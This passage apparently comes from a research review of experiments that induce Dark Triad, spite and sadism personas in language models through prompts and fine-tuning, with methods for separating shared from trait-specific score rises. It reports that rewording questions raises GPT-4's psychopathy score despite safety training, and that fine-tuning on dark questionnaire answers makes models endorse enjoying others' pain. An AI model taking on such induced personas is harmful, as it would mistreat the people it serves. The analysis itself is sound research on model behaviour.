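A researcher could not tell from the scores which trait they had induced, even though they would conclude that all three inductions had worked if they looked only at the matched cells, where each induced trait is scored on its own scale.

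If the traits separate almost completely, the table might look like this:

| Induced trait | Spite scale | Sadism scale | Psychopathy scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| Sadism | +0.2 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Psychopathy | +0.2 | +0.2 | +1.5 |

Real results will probably be less tidy, because some prompts are stronger than others and some scales move more easily. Researchers can allow for both with a formula from the analysis of variance:

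specific effect = cell − row mean − column mean + grand mean

The row mean is the persona's average effect across the three scales, and the column mean is the scale's average rise across the three personas. Both include the overall average, so subtracting them removes it twice, and the formula adds it back once.

In the first table every mean is 1.5, so every specific effect is 1.5 − 1.5 − 1.5 + 1.5 = 0. In the second table every mean is about 0.63, so the specific effect is about +0.87 in the matched cells and −0.43 elsewhere. The negative figure means that a score rose less than average, not that it fell. The 0.87 is smaller than the 1.3-point gap between matched and unmatched cells because each matched cell raises its own row and column means. In a three-by-three table, the average specific effect in the matched cells is always two thirds of the average gap.

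The third table is a mixture of the two patterns.

| Induced trait | Spite scale | Sadism scale | Psychopathy scale | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | +1.3 | +0.7 | +1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sadism | +1.1 | +1.6 | +1.5 | 1.4 |
| Psychopathy | +0.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | 1.2 |
| Column mean | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The sadistic persona raises the psychopathy scale almost as much as the sadism scale, but this doesn't show that the scales fail to separate the two traits. The sadistic persona has the strongest overall effect of the three, and the psychopathy scale rises easily under any persona. To find the specific effect, we subtract the persona's average rise and the scale's average rise, then add back the overall average. This gives 1.6 − 1.4 − 1.1 + 1.2 = +0.3 on the sadism scale and 1.5 − 1.4 − 1.4 + 1.2 = −0.1 on the psychopathy scale. The spiteful persona raises its own scale less than the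 other two raise theirs, but its specific effect is the largest, at +0.4.

Specific effects would stay the same if every cell rose by a point, even though all the personas would then be much darker. Researchers should therefore also report the shared rise, which they can estimate by averaging the six unmatched cells. This average is 1.5 in the first table, 0.2 in the second and about 1.0 in the third. The matched cells in the third table average about 1.5, so roughly two thirds of the rise is shared.

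### Why the highest score can mislead

Suppose the unmodified model in the third table had baselines of 1.8 for spite, 1.4 for sadism and 2.2 for psychopathy. Adding these baselines to the changes gives the personas' raw scores.

| Induced trait | Spite scale | Sadism scale | Psychopathy scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spite | 3.1 | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Sadism | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Psychopathy | 2.7 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

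All three personas now score highest on psychopathy, but only because that scale started higher. A researcher who looked only at the top score would wrongly conclude that each induction had produced a psychopath. Lulla and colleagues found a similar pattern. All their dark models scored highest on Machiavellianism, although psychopathy had risen most from its lower baseline.

Researchers can calculate the specific effect without subtracting the baseline and still avoid this mistake. A scale's baseline adds the same amount to every cell in its column and to the column mean, so it cancels out. It does not cancel out of the shared rise, so researchers need the baseline to calculate that.

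People's baselines also differ by scale. In *Lighting the Dark Side of the Model*, Kratzke, Beuter and Janneck (2026) report pooled SD3 averages for 998 people of 3.20 for Machiavellianism, 2.83 for narcissism and 2.16 for psychopathy. Because the spread of scores also differs, one point is about 1.6 standard deviations on psychopathy but 1.9 on narcissism, so the same rise in points is a somewhat larger shift on narcissism by human standards. Researchers could report the table in both points and standard deviations and check that the pattern holds in both.

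### Differences between people and changes in one model

Even if the scales collapsed completely into one factor, that would not by itself replicate the D factor, because D describes differences between people, while the induction experiment measures changes in one model's scores.

The two kinds of evidence can conflict. Faster typists may make fewer mistakes because they are more skilled, yet any one typist will make more mistakes by speeding up. Similarly, dark traits could correlate across a population even if each could be changed separately. An actor can play a spiteful character who takes no pleasure in pain, however rare such people are. If a model did the same, it would show that the scales can distinguish spite from sadism, but it would not be evidence against D in humans.

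A shared rise in one model may also have a cause unrelated to personality structure. Kratzke and colleagues suggest that persona prompts activate several broad associations from the training data at once, instead of a coherent set of traits. To look for something like D, researchers would need to test many models or personas that differ in how dark they are and analyse how their scores on the different scales correlate.

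An experiment that briefly changes people's traits would be a closer human comparison. Themelidis and Davies (2021), in *Creating evil*, tried to induce sadistic tendencies with a brief picture-based procedure. Reynolds (2020) describes the study in *Viewing images of injuries can enhance people's sadistic tendencies*, a title that summarizes the main result. Adding spite and psychopathy scales to such an experiment could fill in one row of a table of human results. Researchers could also ask volunteers to answer as a spiteful, sadistic or psychopathic character. If the volunteers' scores also collapsed into one factor, the cause would probably be the scales or common ideas about villains rather than the model.

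### Prompts that imply general wickedness

A prompt that describes a sadist also describes a bad person, and the model may respond mainly to the badness. Popa, Cola and colleagues (2026), in *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs*, found that most models raised their Dark Triad scores when the situation merely gave them a reason to look bad. With Weber and colleagues' antagonistic persona, GPT-4 averaged between 4.17 and 4.58 out of 5 on every trait in the Dark Factor test, although the role did not single out spite, sadism or psychopathy.

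The control is a "generally bad" persona, which the prompt describes as wicked without giving a motive. Suppose it raises spite by 1.1, sadism by 1.0 and psychopathy by 1.4. The sadistic persona in the third table raised them by 1.1, 1.6 and 1.5. The differences are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, so describing the character as a sadist mainly added sadism. If all three differences were close to zero, describing the character as sadistic would have had about the same effect as describing it as bad.

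Researchers also need a persona that is harsh but not cruel, such as a drill instructor who shouts at recruits but wants them to succeed and dislikes seeing them hurt. If the instructor's sadism score rises nearly as much as the sadist's, the scale is picking up toughness or a rude tone. This could easily happen because some items don't require a wish for suffering. *Understanding Sadism* points out that a person can find a fist fight exciting without wanting anyone to suffer. An ordinary persona, such as a gardener, would show whether merely playing a character changes the scores.

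Deciding how much each prompt should specify about the other traits is harder. The sadist's prompt could add that he never gives anything up to hurt people and is neither reckless nor dishonest, but low scores on the other scales would then partly reflect the model following instructions. Without those additions, the model has to fill in the rest of the character, and scores that rise together may reflect its associations with sadism. It would be best to run both versions. If the scores separate only when the prompt rules out the other traits, the scales can distinguish the traits and the model combines them by default. If the scores rise together even then, the scales are the most likely cause, though the model may also have ignored part of the prompt.

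### Overlapping items and ceiling scores

Scores on two scales can rise together just because some of their items overlap. Suppose someone who was only spiteful would also agree with two of the ten items on a sadism scale. If inducing spite raised the answers to those two items by three points and left the other eight unchanged, the average sadism score would rise by (2 × 3)/10 = 0.6.

Researchers can reduce this problem by asking judges to assign each item to a trait without knowing which scale it comes from, then rescoring the scales without the items on which the judges disagree. It would also help to report the change in each item, because a rise of 0.6 that comes from two items means something different from a small rise in all ten. When researchers induce traits by fine-tuning on questionnaires, they should test the model on different questionnaires. Lulla and colleagues did this with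 the SD3, which shares no items with their training data. But items with different wording can still measure nearly the same thing.

Strong inductions create another problem, because scores cannot rise past the top of the scale. Suppose the maximum score is 5, all three baselines are 2, and without that limit each persona would raise its own scale by 4 points and the others by 3. The matched scores would reach 6 but stop at 5, the same score as the others. Every cell then contains +3, so the traits appear to collapse completely despite a real difference between them.

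Published scores come close to this limit. When Berg and Lulla prompted a model to adopt a Machiavellian persona, it averaged 4.66 on the SD3 and 5.00 on callousness, with almost no variation between trials. Researchers can avoid the ceiling by inducing each trait at several strengths and comparing the personas where their scores fall mid-range. They could also adjust the prompts until each persona raises the score on its own scale by the same amount, then compare scores on the other scales.

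Refusals can have the opposite effect and make traits look more distinct than they are. Lee and colleagues found that models refused to answer nearly half the questions in ordinary self-assessment questionnaires. If a psychopathic persona admits to being rude but declines to answer questions about hurting people, safety training may be keeping its sadism score low. Researchers should therefore report refusals for each cell and check that scores on every scale can change. Wu and Shi made a similar check. When they stated outright that the whistleblower wanted to harm his colleague, the model's ratings of that motive rose.

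### A habit of agreeing

Language models may agree with statements regardless of their content. The post *LLM psychometrics and prompt induced psychopathy* lists an unusually strong bias towards agreement as one of the main criticisms of giving them personality tests. Popa and colleagues cite research in which models agreed that they were extroverts and also that they were introverts.

This habit affects the SD3 scales unequally. The item list in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) has no reverse-scored items for Machiavellianism and three for narcissism. Berg and Lulla count five in the whole questionnaire, which leaves two for psychopathy. A model that strongly agreed with everything would get these scores:

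- Machiavellianism: 5.00
- Psychopathy: (7 × 5 + 2 × 1)/9 = 4.11
- Narcissism: (6 × 5 + 3 × 1)/9 = 3.67

If a model agrees with every statement, its scores look like the profile of a schemer with some psychopathic tendencies, even though it has not distinguished between the statements. Subtracting the baseline removes this effect only if the model agreed just as readily before the induction. Lulla and colleagues balanced their training data so that half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which should at least avoid teaching the model to agree with everything.

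Researchers can give every scale the same balance as the D16 by writing a reversed version of each item. They can also avoid asking for agreement by using a test like Lee and colleagues' TRAIT, which describes a situation and offers four possible actions, two typical of someone high in the trait and two of someone low in it. Reordering the options affected answers less than half as often on TRAIT as on the SD3, but it still affected more than a quarter of TRAIT answers.

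Earlier answers can also influence later ones. Weber and colleagues gave GPT-4 the Dark Factor test and a Big Five test in the same session. Dark Factor and Agreeableness scores correlated at −.66 when the Dark Factor test came first and −.82 when it came second. A model that has just described itself as spiteful may give matching answers on the sadism scale. Giving each questionnaire in a new conversation prevents this.

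### Repeated samples from one model

When one model answers a questionnaire many times, the answers show how that model responds to one prompt and shouldn't be treated as coming from different people. Weber and colleagues ran each test 100 times and treated the runs as independent because the model kept no memory between them. That is reasonable for comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4, but it can't show how language models in general behave.

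Some of the effect sizes in this research are enormous as a result. Cohen's *d*, a common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation of the scores. Berg and Lulla's prompted persona averaged 4.66 on the SD3, compared with 2.56 for the unmodified model. Each average came from five trials, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Dividing the difference of 2.10 by 0.02 gives 105, and the published figure, calculated before rounding, is 109.15. Kratzke and colleagues report much larger standard deviations for people, from 0.53 to 0.62 across the three SD3 scales. Dividing by these instead gives a change of 3.4 to 4 standard deviations, which is still very large.

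Large numbers of runs can also make trivial differences statistically significant. Kratzke and colleagues collected more than 540,000 responses from 12 models and emphasised effect sizes for this reason. Lulla and colleagues used seven base models, but their analysis of variance has 357 residual degrees of freedom, so they counted repeated runs as separate observations.

A sounder analysis would average each model's runs and calculate one set of specific effects per model. Eight base models would then give eight estimates of the specific effect of inducing sadism, however many times each model had answered. The researchers should also use several differently worded prompts for each trait, or several training runs if they induce it by fine-tuning, because an odd phrase in a single prompt could produce the same pattern in all eight models.

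## Personas induced by prompts

Prompting is the easiest way to induce a trait, and two experiments have used it to induce each Dark Triad trait and measure the effect on all three trait scales. In one, each prompt mainly raised scores on the scale for its own trait, while in the other, every dark prompt raised scores on all three scales by almost the same amount. Neither experiment induced spite or sadism, so both provide only indirect evidence about those traits.

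### Descriptions without labels

*Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* is mainly about stereotypes. Six models wrote work documents, such as lesson plans and repair checklists, in the voice of Indian workers with various personalities. To check the personality prompts, the researchers gave the SD3 to a seventh model, GPT-5.2, under a "high" and a "low" description of each Dark Triad trait.

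None of the descriptions includes the name of its trait. The high-psychopathy prompt describes someone who acts impulsively, ignores risks, responds harshly to provocation and shows little restraint in harming or exploiting others. The Machiavellian manages information, alliances and timing for personal advantage, and the narcissist feels exceptional and expects admiration. The descriptions for low levels of each trait are roughly the opposite.

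The table gives GPT-5.2's scores under the high description, with the low description in brackets. Each scale runs from 9 to 45.

| Trait described | Machiavellianism scale | Narcissism scale | Psychopathy scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 44 (12) | 27 (25) | 27 (18) |
| Narcissism | 25 (16) | 44 (10) | 19 (13) |
| Psychopathy | 27 (17) | 23 (18) | 37 (10) |

GPT-5.2 has no score without a persona, so the gap between the high and low descriptions is the best available measure of a rise. This gap averages 31 points on the matched scales and 6.8 on the others, so about 22% of it is shared. The specific effects are +15.6 for Machiavellianism, +18.9 for narcissism and +13.9 for psychopathy.

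Even 22% may be too high, because the low descriptions probably pulled some of the unmatched scores down. Kratzke and colleagues report human averages that come to 28.8 for Machiavellianism, 25.5 for narcissism and 19.4 for psychopathy on this scale. By comparison, GPT-5.2's narcissist persona is about average in psychopathy, and its psychopath persona is slightly below average in narcissism.

The one clear exception is the Machiavellian persona's score of 27 on psychopathy. Choosing the midpoint on all nine items gives exactly this score, so the model may have answered neutrally throughout. Or it may have agreed with the items that suit a schemer, such as saying anything to get what one wants, and disagreed with those about recklessness. The published totals fit both explanations.

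The matched scores are less impressive than they look, because the descriptions follow the SD3 closely. Its Machiavellianism items mention collecting information to use against people, winning over important people and waiting for the right time to take revenge, and the prompt mentions information, alliances and timing. GPT-5.2 could score 44 by matching the items to its instructions. But this doesn't explain why its scores on the other scales were only moderate. The Machiavellian prompt didn't rule out vanity or recklessness, so the model could have added the other traits of a stock villain, but it mostly didn't.

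This is the best evidence from prompting that a model can distinguish dark traits, but it comes from one model and one wording of each description.

### A scenario test on which the traits rise together

Lee and colleagues got very different results with TRAIT, their test of how a model would act in everyday situations. They started with 71 items from the SD3 and a Big Five questionnaire. GPT-4 expanded these into 1,600 descriptions of personality and wrote five scenarios for each, giving 8,000 questions, 1,000 per trait. Two annotators with training in psychology judged whether answers were high or low in the trait, and were right 97.5% of the time on a sample of 200 items. A model's score is the percentage of questions on which it prefers an answer typical of the trait.

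They then told GPT-3.5 that it was high or low in a trait. The table gives its scores under the high prompt, with its scores under the low prompt in brackets. The last row, for Agreeableness, gives the low-prompt score first, so the darker persona comes first in every row.

| Trait prompted | Machiavellianism score | Narcissism score | Psychopathy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 97.3 (9.3) | 78.0 (1.7) | 83.3 (1.0) |
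| Narcissism | 85.7 (6.0) | 95.7 (5.3) | 81.7 (1.3) |
| Psychopathy | 91.7 (8.3) | 89.0 (3.0) | 98.7 (11.7) |
| Low Agreeableness | 83.0 (5.0) | 78.0 (1.3) | 81.3 (1.7) |

For the three dark prompts, the gap between high and low averages 88.5 points on the matched scales and 81.4 on the others, so 92% of the gap is shared. The figure is 85% when measured from GPT-3.5's scores without a persona. Lee and colleagues also report correlations of .90 to .97 between the dark traits in prompted models, compared with .25 to .50 in people. They suspect the explicit prompts are responsible, which seems right because prompts that push every score towards 0 or 100 will produce correlations close to 1.

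The last row, where the model was told only to be disagreeable, works as a control, similar to a "generally bad" persona. That model scored about as high on psychopathy as one told to be Machiavellian or narcissistic. Subtracting this row from the others shows what each dark prompt added.

| Trait prompted | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +14.3 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
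| Narcissism | +2.7 | +17.7 | +0.4 |
| Psychopathy | +8.7 | +11.0 | +17.4 |

The Machiavellian and narcissistic prompts each added almost nothing except their own trait. GPT-3.5 responded to the difference between them, but most of each score came from a general unpleasantness that the disagreeable persona also had. The trait-specific part may be larger than it appears, because each persona's score on its own trait was already close to the maximum of 100.

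### Why the two tables disagree

The prompts are one likely reason. GPT-5.2 received a description with no label, while GPT-3.5 received the name of the trait. Lee and colleagues write that they added an explanation of each trait from the Big Five Inventory, but that questionnaire doesn't cover the Dark Triad, so it is unclear how much the dark prompts contained beyond the label. "Psychopath" is also an insult, and a model could respond to that meaning of the word.

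The format of the test matters too, because the answers to each TRAIT question differ on only one trait. A psychopathic persona answering a narcissism question may have to choose between boasting and being considerate, with no reckless option, and will probably boast. On the SD3, it can disagree that people see it as a natural leader. TRAIT also counts only the preferred answer, so a persona that leans slightly towards the darker option on every question scores 100.

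A third difference is the model. GPT-3.5 is much older than GPT-5.2 and may represent each trait more crudely. The two tables alone can't separate these explanations. Someone would have to give one model both tests under both kinds of prompt, which would cost very little.

### Whether models resist psychopathy

Lee and colleagues concluded that simple prompts have limited success in eliciting high psychopathy. Across four models, prompting for psychopathy produced an average score of 79.8, compared with 87.3 for Machiavellianism and 85.4 for narcissism. The results are more mixed when each model's scores with no persona are compared with its scores with a high persona.

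| Model | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 11.0 → 98.8 | 7.5 → 99.4 | 0.3 → 72.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.0 → 97.4 | 15.5 → 95.6 | 9.7 → 98.9 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 15.6 → 76.4 | 12.7 → 72.4 | 6.9 → 76.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 29.9 → 77.1 | 19.4 → 74.6 | 21.4 → 72.2 |

Psychopathy was clearly harder to induce than the other traits only in GPT-4. In GPT-3.5 and Mistral, it rose the most. GPT-4's average also combines very different scores for different question wordings. Its psychopathic persona scored 37.3 when asked which suggestion it would like to give, 80.0 with a second wording and 99.7 when the question listed only the situation and the options.

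Lee and colleagues conjecture that safety training suppresses psychopathy because it is the dark trait closest to the harms that developers try to prevent. Results from Llama-2-13B-chat give this some support, since it played a Machiavellian or a narcissist better than the 7B version did but scored lower on psychopathy (61.7 against 72.0). Still, if rewording a question can raise GPT-4's score by 62 points, safety training has not removed its ability to play a psychopath. Language models' questionnaire answers are generally unstable, though a 62-point change is extreme.

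Persona prompts easily raise newer models' scores on the SD3. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) prompted five models with lists of Big Five adjectives, each preceded by "extremely". The prompts named no dark trait. GPT-4.1 averaged 1.33 out of 5 on the psychopathy scale without a persona and 4.56 with a very disagreeable one. When the persona was also careless and neurotic, GPT-4.1 averaged 4.89 and Llama-3-70B averaged the maximum of 5.

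### Ordinary adjectives and dark scores

The same experiment helps test whether one factor controls the dark scales, because its prompts were not written to produce dark traits one at a time. The table shows the changes Fitz and colleagues report, averaged across the five models and converted to points on the SD3's 1-to-5 scale.

| Persona | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
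| Very disagreeable | +2.20 | +1.05 | +2.66 |
| Very extraverted | −0.71 | +1.76 | +1.14 |
| Very careless | +0.31 | −0.29 | +1.41 |
| Very neurotic | +1.20 | −0.51 | +2.36 |
| Neither high nor low on any trait | +0.18 | −0.22 | +0.94 |

The three scales measure more than one thing, since an extraverted persona raised narcissism and lowered Machiavellianism in all five models. A careless persona raised psychopathy more than either of the other scales, also in all five. Both results fit the SD3's items, which count leadership and a love of attention towards narcissism and recklessness towards psychopathy. They also resemble the findings in humans, where disinhibition is the part of psychopathy outside the common core.

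Disagreeableness comes closest to a general dark factor. It raised all three scales in every model, although narcissism hardly rose in the two Llama-3 models. This fits the view of some psychologists that the core of the dark traits is just low Agreeableness.

In the last row, psychopathy rose by almost a point even though the prompt only asked for someone average in every respect. GPT-4.1's psychopathy score went from 1.33 to 2.78, while its other two scores moved to about 3. The model had apparently stopped rejecting the psychopathy items and started giving neutral answers. Any persona that weakens a model's usual denials will therefore look more psychopathic, and this may explain part of the large increase under the disagreeable persona. Subtracting the neutral persona's changes from the disagreeable one's leaves increases of 2.02, 1.27 and 1.72, with Machiavellianism now the largest.

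### Jobs with a bad reputation

A prompt can raise psychopathy scores without describing a personality. In a 2024 experiment, a participant in an AI safety course assigned jobs to nine models and then gave them the LSRP, a psychopathy questionnaire. A typical prompt assigned the model the role of a banker named James or an AI banking system named Gamma. The experiment used 9,412 prompts and produced almost 85,000 conversations.

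Without a role, the models scored between 1.5 and 2.0 out of 5, which is normal for people. Most models showed a similar pattern across jobs, with hedge fund managers near the top and community organisers near the bottom. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, up to 3.17, when it played male hedge fund managers. The experimenter thinks the models repeat popular stereotypes. This is plausible because hedge fund managers have a reputation for manipulation, including in films, and the models had no other information about the character.

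GPT-4o scored high in many jobs partly because it gave neutral answers, even about lying. Answering all 26 items neutrally gives a score of 3, which is higher than about three quarters of people get. Reversing the order of the response scale changed 30% of the answers, though usually by only one step. Because the experiment used a single questionnaire, it can't show whether the hedge fund managers were specifically psychopathic or would have scored just as high on spite and sadism.

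### Models with a reason to look bad

Popa and colleagues gave seven models a reason to look good or bad and measured all three Dark Triad traits with TRAIT. The models included GPT-4.1, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The baseline prompt told them that their answers were private and that nobody would judge them. The other prompts described an assessment with something at stake:

- **Good, job:** selection for a post at a psychological treatment centre.
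- **Good, legal:** a court's review of whether the respondent is ready to return to society.
- **Bad, job:** selection of a senior leader who will make decisions that hurt employees.
- **Bad, legal:** a forensic evaluation that could lead to clinical treatment instead of severe punishment.

None of these prompts told the models how to answer. In the treatment centre setting, Machiavellianism and narcissism scores fell in most models and psychopathy scores fell in all seven, though several models' psychopathy scores were already near the minimum. The court review had smaller effects, and psychopathy rose in DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemma 3. When the situation rewarded looking bad, Machiavellianism and narcissism rose in most models, especially for the leadership job. Psychopathy rose in some models, barely changed in many and fell in others.

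This could mean that the models resist psychopathy, but the prompts are ambiguous. A company that wants a leader for painful layoffs may well want someone calculating but has no obvious use for someone reckless. A defendant might also think a cold, antisocial profile would lead to prison. So some of the difference between the traits may be a sensible response to the situation.

In a follow-up, the researchers used a new job prompt that explicitly asked for a "ruthless strategic profile". Machiavellianism and narcissism scores each rose by more than 70 percentage points in most models. Psychopathy scores also rose a lot in several models, but the increases varied more. Lee and colleagues saw about the same increases in GPT-3.5 when they prompted it to show each trait, with Machiavellianism rising 75 points and narcissism 80. On TRAIT, a model told to look ruthless is therefore hard to distinguish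 from one told to be a narcissist, though no single model received both prompts.

"Ruthless" and "strategic" come close to defining Machiavellianism, so the job prompt is not purely an instruction to look bad. The new legal prompt, which told the models to appear seriously impaired by simulating severe psychological deficits, is further from the Dark Triad. Such deficits don't imply scheming or grandiosity, but Machiavellianism and narcissism scores rose substantially, as did psychopathy. TRAIT has no answers that express confusion or distress, so a model told to seem unwell can do little except choose the worse behaviour. A shared rise produced this way is better evidence about the test than about how the model represents dark traits.

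Refusals make GPT-4.1's results harder to interpret. Under the explicit instructions, between 37.4% and 61.1% of its answers were missing, mainly in the legal setting, compared with fewer than 3% for most of the other models. Its scores come only from the questions it answered, and they showed some of the largest increases of any model. The partial resistance that Lee and colleagues saw in GPT-4 may thus persist in GPT-4.1 as refusals, while the answers it does give are as dark as instructed.

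### From the Dark Triad to spite and sadism

How well the traits separate seems to depend heavily on how specific the prompt is. The most specific prompts, the descriptions given to GPT-5.2, produced the clearest separation. The adjective lists also moved the scales in different directions, as their content would predict. Prompts that only gave a label or asked the model to look bad raised every scale, but all of those results come from TRAIT, whose format encourages scores to rise together. The evidence therefore favours the view that vague prompts produce a generally villainous persona, though the test's format could also explain the pattern.

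None of these prompts describes someone who enjoys another person's pain or would accept a loss to cause harm. The closest is GPT-5.2's psychopath, who retaliates harshly and harms people with little restraint.

It would be easy to write descriptions of spite and sadism in the style of those given to GPT-5.2. One character might give something up to see a rival fail but get no thrill from it, while another might love watching people suffer but never give anything up for it. The traits would probably separate less clearly than they did in GPT-5.2's results. The SD3's narcissism scale is mostly about self-admiration, so a model can easily give a psychopath an ordinary score on it. In people, sadism overlaps much more with psychopathy than with narcissism, so telling a psychopath from a sadist is a harder test for a model than telling a psychopath from a narcissist.

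## Personas induced by fine-tuning

A prompt tells a model what kind of character to play, whereas fine-tuning only shows it examples of what the character would say, so the model has to infer the rest. If a model associates the dark traits with one another, training it on one of them should make it show the others too.

Lulla and colleagues trained models on one Dark Triad trait at a time, and each training raised scores for the other two traits almost as much as for the target trait. A newer experiment that included spite found that training on one trait affected the others much less, but it measured the traits differently.

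### Training sets made from questionnaires

Lulla and colleagues turned existing personality questionnaires into training examples. Each example paired a question about how the model would respond to a statement with the darkest possible answer, which was always "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The Machiavellianism set had 36 statements, the narcissism set 40 and the psychopathy set 64. The researchers also combined all three into a "dark" set of about 140 statements and made a "light" version of every set by reversing the answers.

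The researchers trained a separate copy of each of seven base models on each of these eight sets, for 56 models in total. The base models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the "mini" versions of both, two of Google's Gemini Flash models and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers gave every model the SD3 and several other tests five times. Their system prompt described the model as a simulator of personality profiles for research, so the method combines fine-tuning with some role-play instruction.

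### Almost the same rise on every scale

The table gives the average SD3 scores, from 1 to 5, across the seven base models.

| Training | Machiavellianism scale | Narcissism scale | Psychopathy scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.73 | 2.65 | 2.16 |
| Machiavellianism | 4.22 | 3.60 | 3.86 |
| Narcissism | 3.81 | 3.69 | 3.36 |
| Psychopathy | 3.96 | 3.44 | 3.58 |
| All three traits | 3.99 | 3.76 | 3.57 |

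Subtracting the first row from the next three gives the trait-by-scale table.

| Training | Machiavellianism scale | Narcissism scale | Psychopathy scale | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | +1.49 | +0.95 | +1.70 | 1.38 |
| Narcissism | +1.08 | +1.04 | +1.20 | 1.11 |
| Psychopathy | +1.23 | +0.79 | +1.42 | 1.15 |
| Column mean | 1.27 | 0.93 | 1.44 | 1.21 |

Training on a trait raised that trait's scale by 1.32 points on average and the other scales by 1.16, so about 88% of the rise is shared. After allowing for the row and column means, the specific effect of Machiavellian training is 1.49 − 1.38 − 1.27 + 1.21 = +0.05. The same calculation, with unrounded means, gives +0.22 for narcissism and +0.04 for psychopathy. When GPT-5.2 played characters from detailed descriptions, its specific effects were far larger, at 1.5 to 2.1 points on this scale, but they came from comparing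 high and low personas.

Machiavellian training raised psychopathy scores more than psychopathy training did, but the two otherwise had almost the same pattern of effects. Both raised psychopathy about 0.2 points more than Machiavellianism, and both raised narcissism least. From SD3 scores alone, a researcher could identify the models trained on narcissism, but would have little besides the Machiavellian models' higher overall scores to distinguish them from the models trained on psychopathy.

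Training on all three traits together raised SD3 scores by 1.26 points on average, slightly less than training on the 36 Machiavellian statements alone. Adding the other hundred or so statements therefore did not raise the average score any further.

Lulla and colleagues write that "trait-specific patterns emerged" and that these match findings in people. This is fair for narcissism, which rose most among the single-trait models in the one trained on it, and for Machiavellianism, which was highest after Machiavellian training. But psychopathy rose most after training on something other than psychopathy, so the overall pattern is poor evidence that the SD3 measures three separate traits in these models.

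Lulla and colleagues give a baseline of 2.73 both for Machiavellianism and for the average of all three scales, but the three published baselines average 2.51. If the error is in the Machiavellianism baseline rather than the average, that baseline should be 3.38, and the shared part of the rise would be 86% instead of 88%. The specific effects would not change.

### What the averages may hide

The models' scores varied a lot. Those trained on psychopathy averaged 3.58 on the psychopathy scale, with a standard deviation of 1.27. An even split between scores of 2.3 and 4.85 would produce these figures, and 2.3 is close to the untrained average of 2.16. The average could therefore combine some models that scored very high with others that hardly changed.

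Psychopathy training had less effect on psychopathy than Machiavellian training did, possibly because OpenAI's usage policies ruled out 20 of the 64 psychopathy statements. The four GPT models trained on the remaining 44, while the Gemini and Llama models could use the full set. The policies presumably excluded the most violent or criminal statements, which would have left the GPT models with a milder and less distinctive version of the trait. This would not explain why statements about scheming raised psychopathy by 1.70 points.

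With only seven base models, specific effects of 0.04 and 0.05 are too small to mean much. If most of the variation is between base models, the standard error of the 3.58 average is about 1.27/√7, or 0.48. Comparing differently trained versions of the same base model would be more precise, because each base model would serve as its own control. Even so, the 0.22 for narcissism could easily be partly due to chance.

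The training answers were also all extreme, but the models still learned which ones were dark. A model that chose "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" at random would average 3 on every scale. Psychopathy would rise most, by 0.84 points, because it starts lowest, while narcissism would rise by 0.35 and Machiavellianism by 0.27. All nine scores of the models trained on a single dark trait are above 3. The light models, which learned the same answer format, averaged 1.89 across the SD3, well below the baseline.

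Extreme answers may still hide differences between the traits. For example, a narcissistic persona that would naturally answer 4 on psychopathy items and 5 on narcissism items may answer 5 on both if training has taught it to avoid moderate answers. Lulla and colleagues acknowledge that the models overfitted to the short answer format and became worse at following instructions and less useful in general.

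### Overlap between the training sets

The shared rise may also come from the training data, because the statements do not separate the traits cleanly. The Machiavellianism and psychopathy sets both contain statements about flattery, telling people what they want to hear and how many "suckers" there are. The narcissism set presents the model as finding people easy to manipulate and disliking doing things for others. A model trained on these statements would plausibly give darker answers on more than one SD3 scale.

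Some training items closely resemble SD3 items, although Lulla and colleagues take the lack of shared items as evidence that the models did more than memorise answers. The SD3 item list in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* includes two reverse-scored narcissism items, one about hating to be the centre of attention and one about feeling embarrassed by compliments. The narcissism training set has two statements on each of these subjects. Some of the specific effect for narcissism, the largest of the three, may therefore come from the similarity between the test items and the training statements.

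The overlap explains the psychopathy results less well, because the SD3's psychopathy scale is partly about recklessness and revenge, while the Machiavellian statements are mostly about trust, honesty, status and control. Repeating the training without the ambiguous statements would help separate the two explanations.

### Joy at other people's pain

Lulla and colleagues had no sadism scale, but they did measure affective dissonance. Siamro and Jordan (2025), in *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, judged that five of the affective dissonance subscale's 12 items describe everyday sadism, five describe pleasure at others' misfortune, and two describe displeasure at others' good fortune. One of the sadism items is about enjoying hurting certain people if one could get away with it. In their sample of 392 American adults, the subscale correlated .89 with a factor for everyday sadism. They built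 that factor using some of the same items, which somewhat inflates the correlation, but the subscale is still a reasonable substitute for a sadism scale.

Low scores mean more enjoyment of harm in this experiment.

| Training | Affective dissonance score | Fall from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.64 | – |
| Machiavellianism | 2.39 | 2.25 |
| Narcissism | 3.17 | 1.47 |
| Psychopathy | 2.89 | 1.75 |

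These falls are larger than most of the rises on the SD3, although the untrained models also had further to fall. Surprisingly, the Machiavellianism set moved the models furthest towards enjoying other people's suffering, even though it has almost nothing about pain or cruelty. This is the strongest sign in the experiment that training on one dark trait brings out others that the training data barely mention. The psychopathy set had a smaller effect, although it includes statements about liking fist fights, upsetting people on purpose and not minding the sight of an injured animal. OpenAI may have blocked some of these statements.

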